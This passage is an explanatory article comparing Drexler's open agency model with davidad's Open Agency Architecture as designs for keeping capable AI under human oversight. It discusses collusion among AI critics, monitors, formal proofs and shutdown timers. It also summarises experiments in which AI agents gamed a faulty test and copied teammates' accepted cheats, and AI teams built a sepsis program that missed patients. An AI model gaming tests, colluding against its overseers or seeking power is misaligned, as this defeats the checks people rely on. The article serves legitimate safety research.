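# Eric Drexler's open agency model and davidad's Open Agency Architecture

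## AI as services instead of a single agent: Drexler's 2019 report

The open agency model and the Open Agency Architecture are related proposals for getting useful work out of very capable AI without giving any single system control of the outcome. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, developed the open agency model from a report of his that Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute published in January 2019. David Dalrymple ("davidad"), a computer scientist and mathematician who later led the UK's Safeguarded AI programme, proposed the architecture in December 2022, borrowing the name and many of the broad ideas from Drexler.

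Drexler and davidad both start from the problem of a unitary agent, meaning one AI system that holds goals, makes plans and carries them out itself. If such an agent were far more capable than any person and had the wrong goals, all of that capability would work against the people who built it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard account in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that a very wide range of long-term goals give an agent reason to preserve itself, keep its goals intact, become more intelligent, improve its technology and gather resources. Even a modest-looking goal can do this. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking, around 1990, that a machine bent on playing the best possible chess could have reason to turn everything within reach into chess-playing hardware.

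Most researchers working on this problem have asked how to give such an agent the right goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned the assumption that advanced AI will be a single agent. In his alternative, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), general AI capability is a growing collection of task-focused services, including services that build new ones.

### Services and bounded tasks

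Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program. Translating text for a reader is a service, and so is interpreting images for a self-driving car. He took the idea from software engineering, where programmers specify what a component must do and how other components will call it, and decide separately how it will work internally.

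A generally intelligent system can acquire abilities it lacks. A collection of systems can do this too if some of its members can build new systems on request, so the collection is generally intelligent even if none of its members is.

The safety argument depends on giving systems bounded tasks, which have a defined product and limits on time, budget and scope. A system that translates a sentence is finished once it produces the translation. Acquiring more computers next month or preventing its own shutdown would not improve the translation. But a system with full internet access and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts has a task with no end, and nearly anything might help with it. Drexler points out that such a system could raise the value of a bet against a company's shares by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid.

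Bostrom had also argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. People usually take this as a warning that a highly intelligent machine might have a terrible goal. Drexler uses the same thesis to argue that superhuman intelligence can go with a small goal, and that the drives towards survival and resources need not appear. He adds an argument from efficiency. Training that penalizes computation will tend to remove abilities the task does not need, much as designing a vehicle to be a good bus rules out a land speed record. This works only if developers bound the objective and penalize resource use and side effects. Even then, a planning service can stop on time and stay within its resource limits but produce a plan that involves theft or deception, so someone has to examine the plan.

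Drexler limits the services' tasks but assumes no limit on their intelligence or knowledge. Translation is again his example, since translating a chemistry textbook well requires knowing chemistry, and translating a novel well requires some understanding of human motives. In 2016 Google researchers trained one network of 278 million parameters on twelve language pairs, and it came reasonably close to the best models trained on a single pair. Sentences with the same meaning had similar representations inside the network, whatever their language, which Drexler interprets as a representation of meaning itself. The system was still only a function from one string of text to another. Drexler also describes ways to restrict what a system knows, such as withholding information during training, but these are extra controls that his main argument doesn't depend on.

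He also notes that nobody at Google had to define translation formally, because the training data and the measure of success specified the task well enough. Drexler expects the same to be true of many other tasks, but davidad later took a different approach.

### Faster AI research without a self-improving system

Drexler accepts that AI progress could become as fast as in the usual story of runaway AI, where a system keeps rewriting itself and getting better at it. But he denies that any system has to improve itself for this to happen. He assumes that AI can gradually automate and speed up all human tasks. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks, so AI can gradually automate and speed up all of AI research.

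By 2017 researchers were using machine learning to search for better network designs and training rules, though people still had to define what to search through. If this extends to writing algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips, each tool helps to build the next one. The feedback loop is in the research process as a whole, so an individual tool doesn't have to change after its developers release it.

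Developers can separate a machine's learning from its actions, although we imagine that an intelligent machine must change itself as it acts because people learn by doing. Drexler thinks separating them is also more efficient. A fleet of *N* self-driving cars gathers a given amount of experience in 1/*N* of the time one car needs. The manufacturer can pool that experience, train a new version centrally and test it before release.

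Drexler distinguishes people who take part in the research loop, and may slow it down, from people who oversee it by setting objectives or monitoring results, and need not slow it down. The distinction is useful, but he leaves it to later safety research to determine what the overseers should look for and how they should intervene. That is a large gap in a proposal that relies on monitoring very fast progress.

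### Plans for people to choose from

Services can also help with large, long-term undertakings, by drawing up plans for people who then decide. The familiar worry is that a superintelligent adviser would simply manipulate its client. Drexler's answer turns on what developers train the adviser to maximise, and a little notation makes it clearer. Let V(a) be the expected value of the outcome if the client follows advice *a*, let V₀ be the value if the client ignores it, and let p(a) be the probability that the client follows it. An adviser optimised for results in the world maximises

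p(a)·V(a) + (1 − p(a))·V₀.

Whenever V(a) is greater than V₀, this adviser gains from raising p(a), and one way to do that is to play down the risks. An adviser optimised for V(a) alone gains nothing from persuasion, because its objective does not include p(a), and it can lay out several options with different costs, benefits and risks. Drexler acknowledges that if developers compete for users, and users prefer advice that appeals to them, the market will select for manipulation that no one intended to train.

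Drexler concedes that the need for speed will push people to hand over control of decisions in missile defence or high-frequency trading. Strategic decisions allow more time, so a system able to make excellent decisions can suggest excellent options to people instead. He expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless somebody forces them out.

One of Drexler's examples is biomedical research. An early draft of *The Value Learning Problem*, by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, describes a superintelligent system that is given the task of curing cancer and might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler replies that biomedical research has always been made up of different jobs, such as developing techniques, running experiments, modelling cells, allocating money and treating patients, and that the law already requires human approval at several points. AI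 systems could take over much of this work without anyone first defining human welfare for a machine.

### The forecast and the design claim

*Reframing Superintelligence* forecasts that AI will develop as services. It also makes the design claim that services can provide what people want from AI without a powerful unitary agent. The two claims need separate tests. Drexler says his model is both descriptive and prescriptive, and he considers the overlap fortunate because developers will more readily adopt a safety strategy that fits what they are already doing.

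Drexler predicts that people will probably build artificial general intelligence (AGI) agents unless someone actively prevents it, because so many want to, even though the section containing this prediction is titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value". He hopes that highly capable services will come first and help contain the agents that follow. He gives much better reasons for services coming first than for a long interval before agents follow. Services that can build anything can build an agent, and he grants that they would make it easier. He also warns that groups of services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and he sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents.

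### Would integrated agents win?

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo raised the main objection in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), after several conversations with Drexler. Ngo thought it plausible that services would replace people in most difficult mental work well before anyone built a single superhuman system, but he doubted that this arrangement would last. He argued that it is hard to make powerful services safe one by one, or to combine weak ones into anything that can compete with a unified agent.

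Much of Ngo's case is about the difficulty of dividing work among services. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how to split that between an understanding service and an essay-writing service. He did not object to modular AI in itself, but he argued that structures a network learns for itself would outperform modules whose roles people can specify, or even understand, just as learned representations had already outperformed hand-built ones in machine learning. He also argued that if many services need the same faculties, it is more efficient to build those faculties once, in a system that learns new tasks quickly.

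Ngo also expected firms to remove people from the loop. If a chief executive can no longer improve on one AI system's advice or on how another carries it out, employing that person only adds cost. Without the executive, the remaining systems may well end up pursuing a goal as open-ended as shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and, by Ngo's account, thought it more relevant than other threats.

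Drexler had already partly addressed the performance of integrated systems in his report. He argued that a single system that does everything must still contain all the parts, and that integrating them only hides them. He thought broad abilities would come from combining focused ones. A driving system trained only on roads would have few examples of a child running after a ball, while a model of human behaviour also trained on playgrounds would have learned about it. The example is good, but it supports broad training at least as well as it supports separate parts.

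OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report came out. Developers then moved to foundation models, large networks that they train once on very broad data and adapt to many uses. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, describes the neglect of foundation models as the report's central fault. According to the post, the report gave the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, though Drexler may not have meant this.

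Drexler's July 2023 retrospective, *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, reviews most of the report's sections and marks what had held up. He admits that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas one language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. This "significantly (but not decisively)" weakened his argument that a single general agent would be harder to build than a set of services. General agents now looked easier to build than he had thought, and he expected people to build them. He also wasn't reassured by the models' lack of fixed goals, since a model that can play many characters can play a power-seeking one.

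Drexler maintained his claim about design. Developers were already adapting general models to particular jobs through further training and prompts, and he concluded that generality makes specialisation easier. Language models had also learned a great deal about the world from text while taking little or no action in it, which fitted his separation of learning from doing. He still held that a powerful unitary agent is riskier and harder to develop than an equally capable arrangement of task-focused agents, and wrote that he knew of "no persuasive argument" that the unitary kind is more valuable. This responds to Ngo more on safety than on competition, since a firm would have a reason to choose an integrated system if it were cheaper or worked better.

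### Agents on sale in 2026

By late 2026, companies were selling general-purpose models to consumers as agents. OpenAI began in 2025 by releasing Operator and then ChatGPT agent to paying subscribers. Both could use websites on a user's behalf, for example to fill in forms or order groceries. Google and Anthropic also sell agents built on their general-purpose models.

Whether this refutes the forecast depends on how broadly one defines "service". Drexler always counted stable, task-focused agents as services, and an assistant that buys train tickets for a customer is plainly serving a client. By that definition, almost any commercial product would confirm the forecast. Ngo had worried in 2019 that "service" might prove as fuzzy as the idea of AGI it replaced. Drexler's more specific expectations are a fairer test. He expected specialised systems and little practical demand for general agents,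 but the products are general and several companies now compete to supply such agents. He was more accurate in expecting useful services to arrive before capable agents, since people used language models for translation and conversation for years before companies sold them as agents on this scale. Still, the 2019 forecast was largely wrong about the form AI products would take, and Drexler had already conceded part of this in the 2023 retrospective.

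The design claim is harder to judge from sales. People might buy agents even if a well-organised set of services could do the same work, and even if the agents are unsafe. Consumer agents do count against one of Drexler's supporting arguments, that people lose little by choosing among good options themselves, because customers buy agents partly to avoid choosing. But these are mostly small decisions, such as purchases and emails. Drexler's claim about authority concerned strategic choices by governments and senior managers, and consumer products are poor evidence about those.

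A direct test would give the same long, messy job to a structured group of bounded services and to an integrated agent of similar ability, then compare the cost, the quality of the work and the harm each does when it fails. Neither Drexler nor Ngo had such a comparison. Drexler could not have run one in 2019 even in principle, because he had described the kinds of parts he wanted but had not settled how they should fit together.

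## Separate systems to propose, judge and act: the open agency model, 2022 to 2023

Drexler explained how the parts should fit together in *The Open Agency Model*, a short essay published in February 2023, two months after davidad's Open Agency Architecture. He based the model on how people use large language models, which can produce many different outputs from one prompt, most of which people discard. He wanted people to treat plans the same way.

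In Drexler's model, a person gives a goal as a prompt to several generative models, which return a range of plans. Other systems, independent of the planners, criticise and compare the plans, and people use this advice to choose one. Task-focused agents then carry out the plan in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget. Separate monitors check the results and help people revise the plan.

Drexler accepts a single agent for driving a car or playing a board game, where decisions are fast and the job is narrow. He designed the open agency model for jobs such as building a factory or developing a drug, which need many skills over a long time.

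### Developing a drug

Drexler doesn't work through the drug example, but it shows what each role does. Suppose a public health institute wants a treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis. Its staff write a prompt with the goal, a $200 million budget, an eight-year deadline and descriptions of some earlier programmes. Five planning models return forty plans, some starting from existing antibiotics and others from new compounds. At this point the staff can reject all forty plans and rewrite the goal.

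Other systems then serve as critics. One estimates toxicity, another checks the costs, and a third, acting as a red team, looks for ways each plan could fail or do harm. The institute's board receives the best five plans with the arguments for and against each, and it can choose one, ask for changes or turn them all down.

Say the board picks a plan based on a new compound. One agent designs variants of the molecule and another runs the robotic laboratory that makes them. Neither agent can start animal tests until a person has approved the data, as the plan requires. An ethics committee and the regulator can each block the first human trial. During the trial, a monitoring system that had no part in the design compares patients' liver results with the forecast. If the results are worse, the board can halt the trial and give the planners a new prompt that includes those results.

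One commenter on the essay noticed that some arrows in Drexler's diagram bypass the humans, and concluded that software could also do the judging. A month later, Drexler stated more clearly in *Role Architectures* (2023) that "choice is a human function", and that AI systems evaluate and explain the options.

### Roles that any model can fill

Drexler describes roles and relationships, and cautions that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". An arbitrarily capable AI model could fill any or all of the roles. The 2023 model therefore depends less on specialised systems than the 2019 report did, since the planner, the critic and the monitor can all be general-purpose language models.

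*Role Architectures* explains how that might work in practice. Similar roles may need only different prompts, and cross-checks require computing time instead of paid staff. The model starts each task, or episode, from the same fixed state and has no memory of earlier tasks unless designers add a store of information that people can inspect. Drexler also wants fault tolerance, meaning that no single proposal, evaluation or action should carry high stakes. Designers could then use models that usually do roughly what people want but occasionally make serious mistakes.

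Drexler also addresses Ngo's argument that learned structures outperform hand-designed ones, though without naming him. He replies that this is a lesson about building and training networks, and that people can still divide up the work they give to a trained model. A very general model can even help them decide how to divide it.

### Four safety problems reconsidered

Corrigibility is the willingness to accept correction. An agent pursuing a goal has reason to resist attempts to change it, but a planning model gets its goal from a prompt, and the next prompt can contain a different one. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler adds that corrigibility is inherent because sensible plans always include ways to revise them. This makes the plans corrigible, but the model that wrote them could still have preferences of its own. Drexler notes in *Role Architectures* that training on human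 feedback might create strong ones.

On interpretability, Drexler argues that an agent can keep its plans internal, whereas an open agency has to write them down so that other systems can act on them. People can reject plans that come with poor explanations. He is much less strict about whether people can read the reasoning behind a plan. When a commenter predicted that AI systems would develop private codes, he replied that there was a strong case for accepting unreadable messages among the models that generate and test proposals. This concession is significant because a plan's purpose can stay hidden even when every step is clear. A commenter on the February essay argued that developers should also examine a network's internal activity while it plans.

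To address power seeking, Drexler proposes bounded tasks, as he did in 2019. On alignment, he argues that people may get only one chance to set a dominant agent's goals, but can keep directing and replacing the systems in an agency.

The same commenter objected that developers could also give a unitary agent a budget and make it write down its plans. That's correct, so these safeguards aren't unique to an open agency. Its distinctive protection is that a planner with a hidden purpose must get its plan past separate critics and then rely on other systems to carry it out.

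### How much a choice can convey

Another commenter doubted that choosing among proposals gives people much control. Choosing one of *N* options conveys at most log₂ *N* bits of information. Evaluating more than about four billion proposals would be infeasible, so the choice could convey at most about 32 bits. A real board choosing among five plans conveys only about 2.3 bits. Even a one-kilobyte proposal contains 8,000 bits, so the planner determines nearly all of it. The commenter suggested showing people two plans at a time and telling the planner which was better, which would yield two billion bits from four billion plans.

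Drexler didn't reply, but his writing contains part of an answer. People also convey what they want through the prompt, which can include constraints, sketches and precedents, and they convey more each time they revise the plan. He also expects language models to predict human preferences fairly well. If they do, people only have to choose among plans that are already reasonable.

Another answer, which Drexler doesn't give, is that the value of a decision doesn't depend on how many bits it contains. For example, the decision to stop a dangerous trial takes only one bit.

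The objection still applies when every proposal shares a flaw, because choosing among them cannot remove it. People also cannot select against a flaw that the critics fail to notice. The commenter's remedy has a drawback too, because a planner that learns from billions of verdicts learns what wins approval. In 2019 Drexler had wanted to keep advisers from having an incentive to seek approval.

### Why the evaluators need not collude

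The open agency model depends on critics that will expose a bad plan. The usual objection is that very intelligent systems would collude against people. Drexler answered this objection in section 20 of the 2019 report and republished the argument online in 2022.

Drexler argues that collusion depends on conditions that designers control. It is harder with many participants, and harder still if one defector can ruin it. It is also harder when the participants have different histories and opposing aims, can communicate only through narrow channels, make single decisions rather than interacting repeatedly, and know little about their wider situation. Developers have other reasons to create most of these conditions. For example, competing proposals improve quality, and a fixed model that treats each question afresh gives more stable results.

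Drexler gives no formula, but a simple one shows why independence matters. Suppose *n* critics examine a deceptive plan, and each independently has probability *q* of exposing it. The probability that they all miss it is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, or about 3% with ten critics and *q* = 0.3. If the ten are copies that always succeed or fail together, the probability is 70%. Filling every role with one model saves money, but it can remove most of the protection that independent critics provide.

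The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky was unpersuaded in 2022. He thought it was hubris to expect people to stop twenty systems much smarter than they are from cooperating if all twenty would do better by it. He argued that the systems wouldn't need similar goals, because each could predict the others' reasoning and cooperate on condition that the others did too. People couldn't predict any of the systems, so they would be left out of the bargain. He also disliked having AI systems watch each other for deception, because those systems would have to think about minds and deceit, and he preferred to build a system that thinks about neither.

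Drexler replied that ruling out a whole class of designs would take something close to a theorem, and that general remarks about smart entities were far from that. Yudkowsky granted that fairly weak systems might fail to cooperate, but asked what they could achieve before somebody built stronger ones. Drexler answered that such systems could excel at bounded work in engineering and planning, and that people could use them to put strong defences in place before then. This makes safety depend on who acts first and whether governments cooperate, and Drexler accepts in the 2023 essay that the necessary coordination may be hard.

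Another commenter objected that copies of one model might collude, and that large language models all learn from much the same text. Drexler answered that he only had to show that some arrangements prevent collusion, so examples of arrangements that fail didn't refute him. The commenter replied that this standard was unhelpful because researchers have to decide which approaches are likely to work, and that nobody knew how to stop copies from colluding. Drexler agreed that likelihood matters. He advised treating several copies as a single source of information, and suggested that auditors could catch a copy in a deception by rerunning it many times from a saved state.

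Drexler refutes the claim that collusion is inevitable. But in his 2019 heading he claims that collusion "can readily be avoided", and a workable arrangement can exist without being easy to find. Even davidad, who found the argument convincing, thought it required large groups and careful design.

Drexler has maintained this position since. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* reprints the 2019 section almost unchanged. He calls progress in alignment extraordinarily important, partly because it makes AI more useful, but denies that safe use of advanced AI must wait for a breakthrough. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026), he still holds that an organisation's structure can produce trustworthy results even if some of its components are unreliable.

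### When agents see each other's work

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments from November 2026 that bear on this argument. The experiments used 20,111 AI agents, and each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

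Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a cheat that the check had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

One experiment added an AI reviewer that ran on the same model as the workers. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, which is encouraging for Drexler, since a separate role was enough to produce an honest judge. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 workers who saw them went on to cheat. Warnings were also much more effective before a cheat was approved than after. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record showed the cheat without a label, but 82% did if the record already marked it as accepted.

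Some evidence also supports episodic tasks. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

These agents were far from the independent evaluators Drexler has in mind. They were workers doing the same job, could read each other's code and had no opposing aims. In the experiments with live teammates, they also all ran on one OpenAI model. Going by Drexler's list, we should expect trouble in those conditions. Using different models might have helped, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

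Drexler's argument concerns systems that cooperate towards an improper goal, but Vaid's agents didn't need to conspire. They mostly seem to have treated a teammate's success as permission to do the same, or as a method to copy, which requires no bargain or trust between agents. Critics who can read each other's verdicts might likewise repeat the first one's mistake, so designers should hide the verdicts until every critic has reported.

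### Good parts and a bad whole

A commenter on the 2023 essay objected more broadly that a system of well-behaved parts can still go wrong as a whole. Good people can make up a harmful corporation, and sensible individual decisions can exhaust a shared resource. Organisations can also be very hard to redirect, so replacing an agent with an agency doesn't guarantee that the system's goals will be easy to change. Another commenter pointed out that the parts of an agency would all be under pressure to win bigger budgets.

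Drexler answered neither of them, but a third commenter did, arguing that the pressure favours honesty because deception leaves a record and people stop using a model they catch lying. This helps against a dishonest component, but not when every component does its own job honestly and the combined result is harmful.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) show this happening in *Aligning AI Teams*. They gave each job to both a single agent and a team of one project manager and eight programmers. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model. One job was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide which mattered more.

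The team's programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 1 to 5 points with the two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points with the other models.

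The agents in a team tended to stay within their assigned modules. They were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program on real data, notice harm or try to fix it. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap, but they explained the news results less well. Bounded tasks were part of the problem, because no agent was assigned the whole program.

Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead, who could change any file, with a document in which the project manager set out safety requirements for the whole system.

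This is close to the comparison that Drexler and Ngo lacked in 2019, and on safety the single agent usually did better. But the teams were not open agencies, because nobody offered them competing plans, no human chose among options, and no independent monitor reported to a person. Drexler now lists oversight as a separate job alongside proposing, choosing and executing, and a monitor responsible for the whole program might have caught the missed patients. But his monitors report to people, whereas the safety lead could step in and fix the problem itself. Nobody has yet tested whether a monitor without that power would do as well. His model also has no equivalent of the safety document. People can put safety limits in a prompt, but he doesn't require anyone to write down what the system as a whole must never do.

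## From judged plans to proved plans: davidad's architecture, December 2022 to 2023

Davidad's architecture requires people to state the limits on a plan in a formal language, and a computer must prove that the plan stays within them before anyone carries it out. He set out the scheme in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an early draft he posted on 20 December 2022.

### What davidad had from Drexler

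Drexler's essay on the open agency model came out in February 2023, so it can't have been davidad's source. His post now links to the essay, but he must have added the link later.

Dalrymple could also have learned Drexler's ideas at the Future of Humanity Institute, where his CV lists a research fellowship from 2021 to 2023. Drexler overlapped with him there as a senior research fellow, according to Drexler's profile at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Dalrymple began his fellowship with metaethics, hoping to align AI with moral truth in case there is any, and then moved to a safety-engineering approach that became OAA.

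The most direct evidence of Drexler's influence is *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an April 2023 explanation of OAA that Kolly and Segerie wrote after discussions with davidad, who proofread it. They say that he drew the name and "many high-level ideas" from Drexler's open agency model. Given the dates, he probably heard about the model in conversation or read a draft. *Open Agency Architecture*, a reference page on LessWrong, where davidad posted, lists Drexler among the people behind the proposal. That seems to overstate his role, since davidad alone posted the proposal and its formal parts have no precedent in Drexler's model.

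Kolly and Segerie don't list the ideas davidad took, but he discusses one of them himself, the argument about collusion. He agreed with it only for large, carefully designed groups. He also agreed with Yudkowsky that when only two systems face each other without constraints, as in proposals to have AIs debate in front of a human judge, collusion becomes close to certain as the systems approach superintelligence.

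### Modelling, planning and acting

OAA separates three activities. People and AI systems first build a world model from scientific data and record what people want. Other AI systems then search for a policy that does well in that model. A policy acts in the real world only after this search. davidad cites MuZero, a game-playing program that learns a model of its game and plans with it, as evidence that this kind of separation can beat a single general-purpose network at some tasks.

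In the modelling stage, AI "modellers" write formal descriptions of how things behave, and people review them as programmers review each other's code. Kolly and Segerie imagine the result as a cross between Google Earth, a Grand Theft Auto game and a space-flight simulator. It would describe the world at several scales, so it could apply the laws of chemistry to a robot doing a chemistry experiment without having to simulate molecules when a robot crosses an empty room. Software would track every edit, who approved it and which disagreements the reviewers agreed to leave unresolved.

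Other AI systems, called "elicitors", help people express their wishes in the language of the model. Some work as adversaries, looking for a course of events that satisfies every stated wish but that people would still hate.

Planning starts once the model and the wishes are in place. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, produces candidate policies. A simulator searches for ways each one could go wrong. A bargaining solver then calculates how well each stakeholder would do under each policy and selects one for which no alternative would make a stakeholder better off without making another worse off. The stakeholders receive reports on this policy and on what is expected to happen without it, and they vote on whether to deploy it.

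Most of Drexler's roles have a rough counterpart here, but four parts of OAA have none.

| Role in Drexler's model | Component of OAA |
|---|---|
| People give a goal as a prompt | Elicitors help stakeholders state their wishes |
| Generative models propose plans | Reinforcement learning produces policies |
| Independent critics look for faults | Adversarial elicitors and a verified simulator look for faults |
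| People choose a plan | Stakeholders vote on the policy that the solver selects |
| Task-focused agents carry out the plan | A top-level policy directs narrow, short-lived policies |
| Monitors check the results | State estimators report conditions to the policies (a partial match) |
| None | Formal world model |
| None | Formal specification of what people want |
| None | Bargaining solver |
| None | Certificate that the policy meets the specification |

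Drexler wants people to read the plan, while davidad wants them to read the world model and the specification. He doesn't expect anyone to understand the policy, much as the rules of Go are simple but its best strategies are already beyond human understanding. People also have less choice in davidad's final vote than Drexler's board has, because the solver has already narrowed the options to one. They have most of their influence earlier, when they write the specification.

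### A guarantee for every model in the set

An ordinary probabilistic model gives one probability for each outcome of an action. davidad also wanted to represent cases where nobody knows which probabilities are right, so he uses a credal set, a set of probability distributions that should include one close to the truth. The set is convex, which means it contains every weighted average of any two distributions in it. Mathematicians have discovered versions of this idea several times. davidad often calls his infra-Bayesian, after a theory by the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy and her collaborator Alexander Appel.

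Let C be the credal set, π a policy, H a harmful event and ε the highest risk that people will accept. The guarantee is then

P(H | π) ≤ ε for every P in C.

An invented example shows how this differs from asking critics for their opinion. A grid operator will accept at most a 1% risk of a major blackout in a city over the winter. One plan uses a new network of batteries that respond almost instantly. The other keeps old gas turbines running on standby, which costs twice as much. Engineers have three models of how the grid might fail, and each gives a different risk of a blackout.

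| Model | Batteries | Turbines |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment fails independently | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Cold weather causes several failures at once | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| One software fault disconnects every battery | 3.0% | 0.8% |

Most critics would choose the batteries, which are cheaper and also safer under the first two models. If they consider the software fault far-fetched and give the three models weights of 70%, 25% and 5%, the average risk is 0.39% for the batteries and 0.54% for the turbines. But davidad's bound has to hold under every model, and the batteries exceed it under the third, while the turbines stay within it with a highest risk of 0.8%. A plan that meets the bound under every model also meets it on the weighted average, since an average of three risks can't exceed the largest.

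The method can go wrong in two ways. If nobody thinks of the software fault, the batteries pass and the operator has a valid proof of a false conclusion. The operator also can't act if somebody adds a model so pessimistic that it gives every plan a 5% risk, because then no plan passes.

Nate Soares summarised part of the plan in a comment on davidad's post. He thought that much of the difficulty lay in choosing the set of models, which has to include one that exposes whatever a hostile system tries to hide, but must also allow some useful policies to pass. He said that if this could work at all, there should be a toy example in which it clearly does. davidad agreed and said that producing one was on his list.

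### A checker that doesn't trust its helpers

The grid example needs only six numbers, but a real policy would be a large neural network acting in a model with a vast number of possible situations. For this reason, davidad relies on model checking, an automated way to prove that a system meets its specification relative to a model.

He mentions branch and bound as one technique. Suppose the checker has to prove that the risk stays below 1% at every combination of temperature and electricity demand. It divides the combinations into regions and calculates an upper bound on the risk in each one. If the bound is below 1%, that region is finished. Otherwise, the checker divides the region again and recalculates.

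An AI system can help by suggesting where to divide. Good suggestions might cut the work enormously. Bad ones waste time, but they can't make the checker accept an unsafe policy, because the checker calculates every figure itself. People would need to understand and trust the checker, but not the AI system that guided it or the proof it found.

This gives davidad a second defence against collusion. An AI system that can change only how long a proof takes has little means of coordinating with other systems or gaining power. The AI critics in Drexler's model have much more influence, since people act on their assessments.

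davidad also argues that a proof would cover every kind of bad behaviour that the specification describes, whatever its cause. Researchers have several theories of why a trained system might turn against its makers in new situations. He doesn't need to know which is right, because the proof concerns what the policy does.

### Four hypotheses

davidad says the plan would work if four hypotheses are true:

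1. Scientific sufficiency: people and AI systems can build a world model that is accurate enough for the job and that a group of people fully understands.
2. Deontic sufficiency: people can identify features of the future that are feasible to keep near zero, and whose staying there makes human survival very likely.
3. Model-checking feasibility: AI-assisted checkers can prove strong bounds on trained policies, and can do so soon enough for a sufficiently strong coalition to switch to this approach.
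4. Time-bounded optimisation: developers can train capable agents to work within a time limit without locking the world into a permanent condition.

The second hypothesis doesn't require a full account of human values. Kolly and Segerie give davidad's analogy that a person who knows nothing about music can still protect their hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels. He hoped to define many of the limits as violations of boundaries, using the mathematical idea of a Markov blanket, the layer through which a thing and its surroundings affect each other, such as the surface of a cell or body. An AI system that respects people's boundaries won't injure them, even if it knows little about what they enjoy.

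The restriction limits what OAA can do. davidad thought OAA could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably couldn't stop them dying of cancer, because cancer develops inside the boundary. Drug development is one of the main jobs Drexler has in mind for an open agency, so OAA as davidad described it in 2023 isn't a safer way to do everything Drexler wants done.

In support of the third hypothesis, Kolly and Segerie cite rapid progress in verifying neural networks. The best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. But model checking for agents trained by reinforcement learning still worked only in simple environments, and Kolly and Segerie weren't sure it would scale within a few years.

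davidad expected that if any hypothesis were false, people would find out before deployment, so that the project would flop and cause no catastrophe. This is reasonable if the modellers can't finish the model or the checker can't find a proof. It is less reassuring if the model is wrong in a way nobody notices, since the proof would then succeed. Some of davidad's modellers would search for events that the model allows but people find very surprising. That could reveal a model that permits too much, but a danger missing from the model won't turn up among the events it allows.

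### A larger job and a more powerful policy

Drexler wants to organise AI for many large jobs, and he says that even defending the world against dangerous systems does not require a world-dominating AI. davidad's OAA is meant for one job, which is to help "ethically end the acute risk period", the years in which someone might build an uncontrollable AI, without creating worse risks of its own. He expected the deployed system to start by building infrastructure on a planetary scale.

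The top-level policy would therefore have great power. It delegates work to narrow policies and writes their training goals, and Kolly and Segerie say it can function almost like an artificial general intelligence. In Drexler's model people keep choosing and revising during the work, whereas in OAA they mostly choose beforehand and then let a learned policy direct the rest. This brings OAA much closer to the unitary agent that Drexler set out to avoid. Davidad accepts the concentration of power because he expects a proof to limit what the policy does with it.

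The two accounts differ on how long the policy stays in charge. In 2022 davidad suggested that the founding coalition might give the top-level policy "some number of decades". In 2023 Kolly and Segerie gave examples of a week for the top-level policy and a minute for the narrow ones. Neither account gives a reason for the change, but Kolly and Segerie warned that relying on a partial specification for decades could be risky, which is consistent with the shorter limit.

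With a one-week limit, people could stop and replan often, as they can in Drexler's model. But building the same planetary infrastructure would then take many week-long policies, each needing a new proof.

The time limit comes from the reward that developers use in training. Up to time T, the agent earns reward for doing its task. After T, it loses reward for every step in which it hasn't shut down, so a well-trained agent finishes its work and stops. davidad called this a shutdown timer and said it isn't a shutdown button. It gives the agent no reason to let people stop it before T, and whatever the agent has built remains after it shuts down.

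### Does the hard problem reappear in one component?

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares (2022) argued that researchers were neglecting the danger that a system's abilities may at some point become general very quickly, and that whatever had kept its behaviour in line may not keep up. He made a related objection to Drexler's services, arguing that if designers divide intelligence into separate parts, either they lose what makes it powerful and the parts don't matter, or one part contains enough general intelligence to bring back "a whole alignment problem (hard parts and all)".

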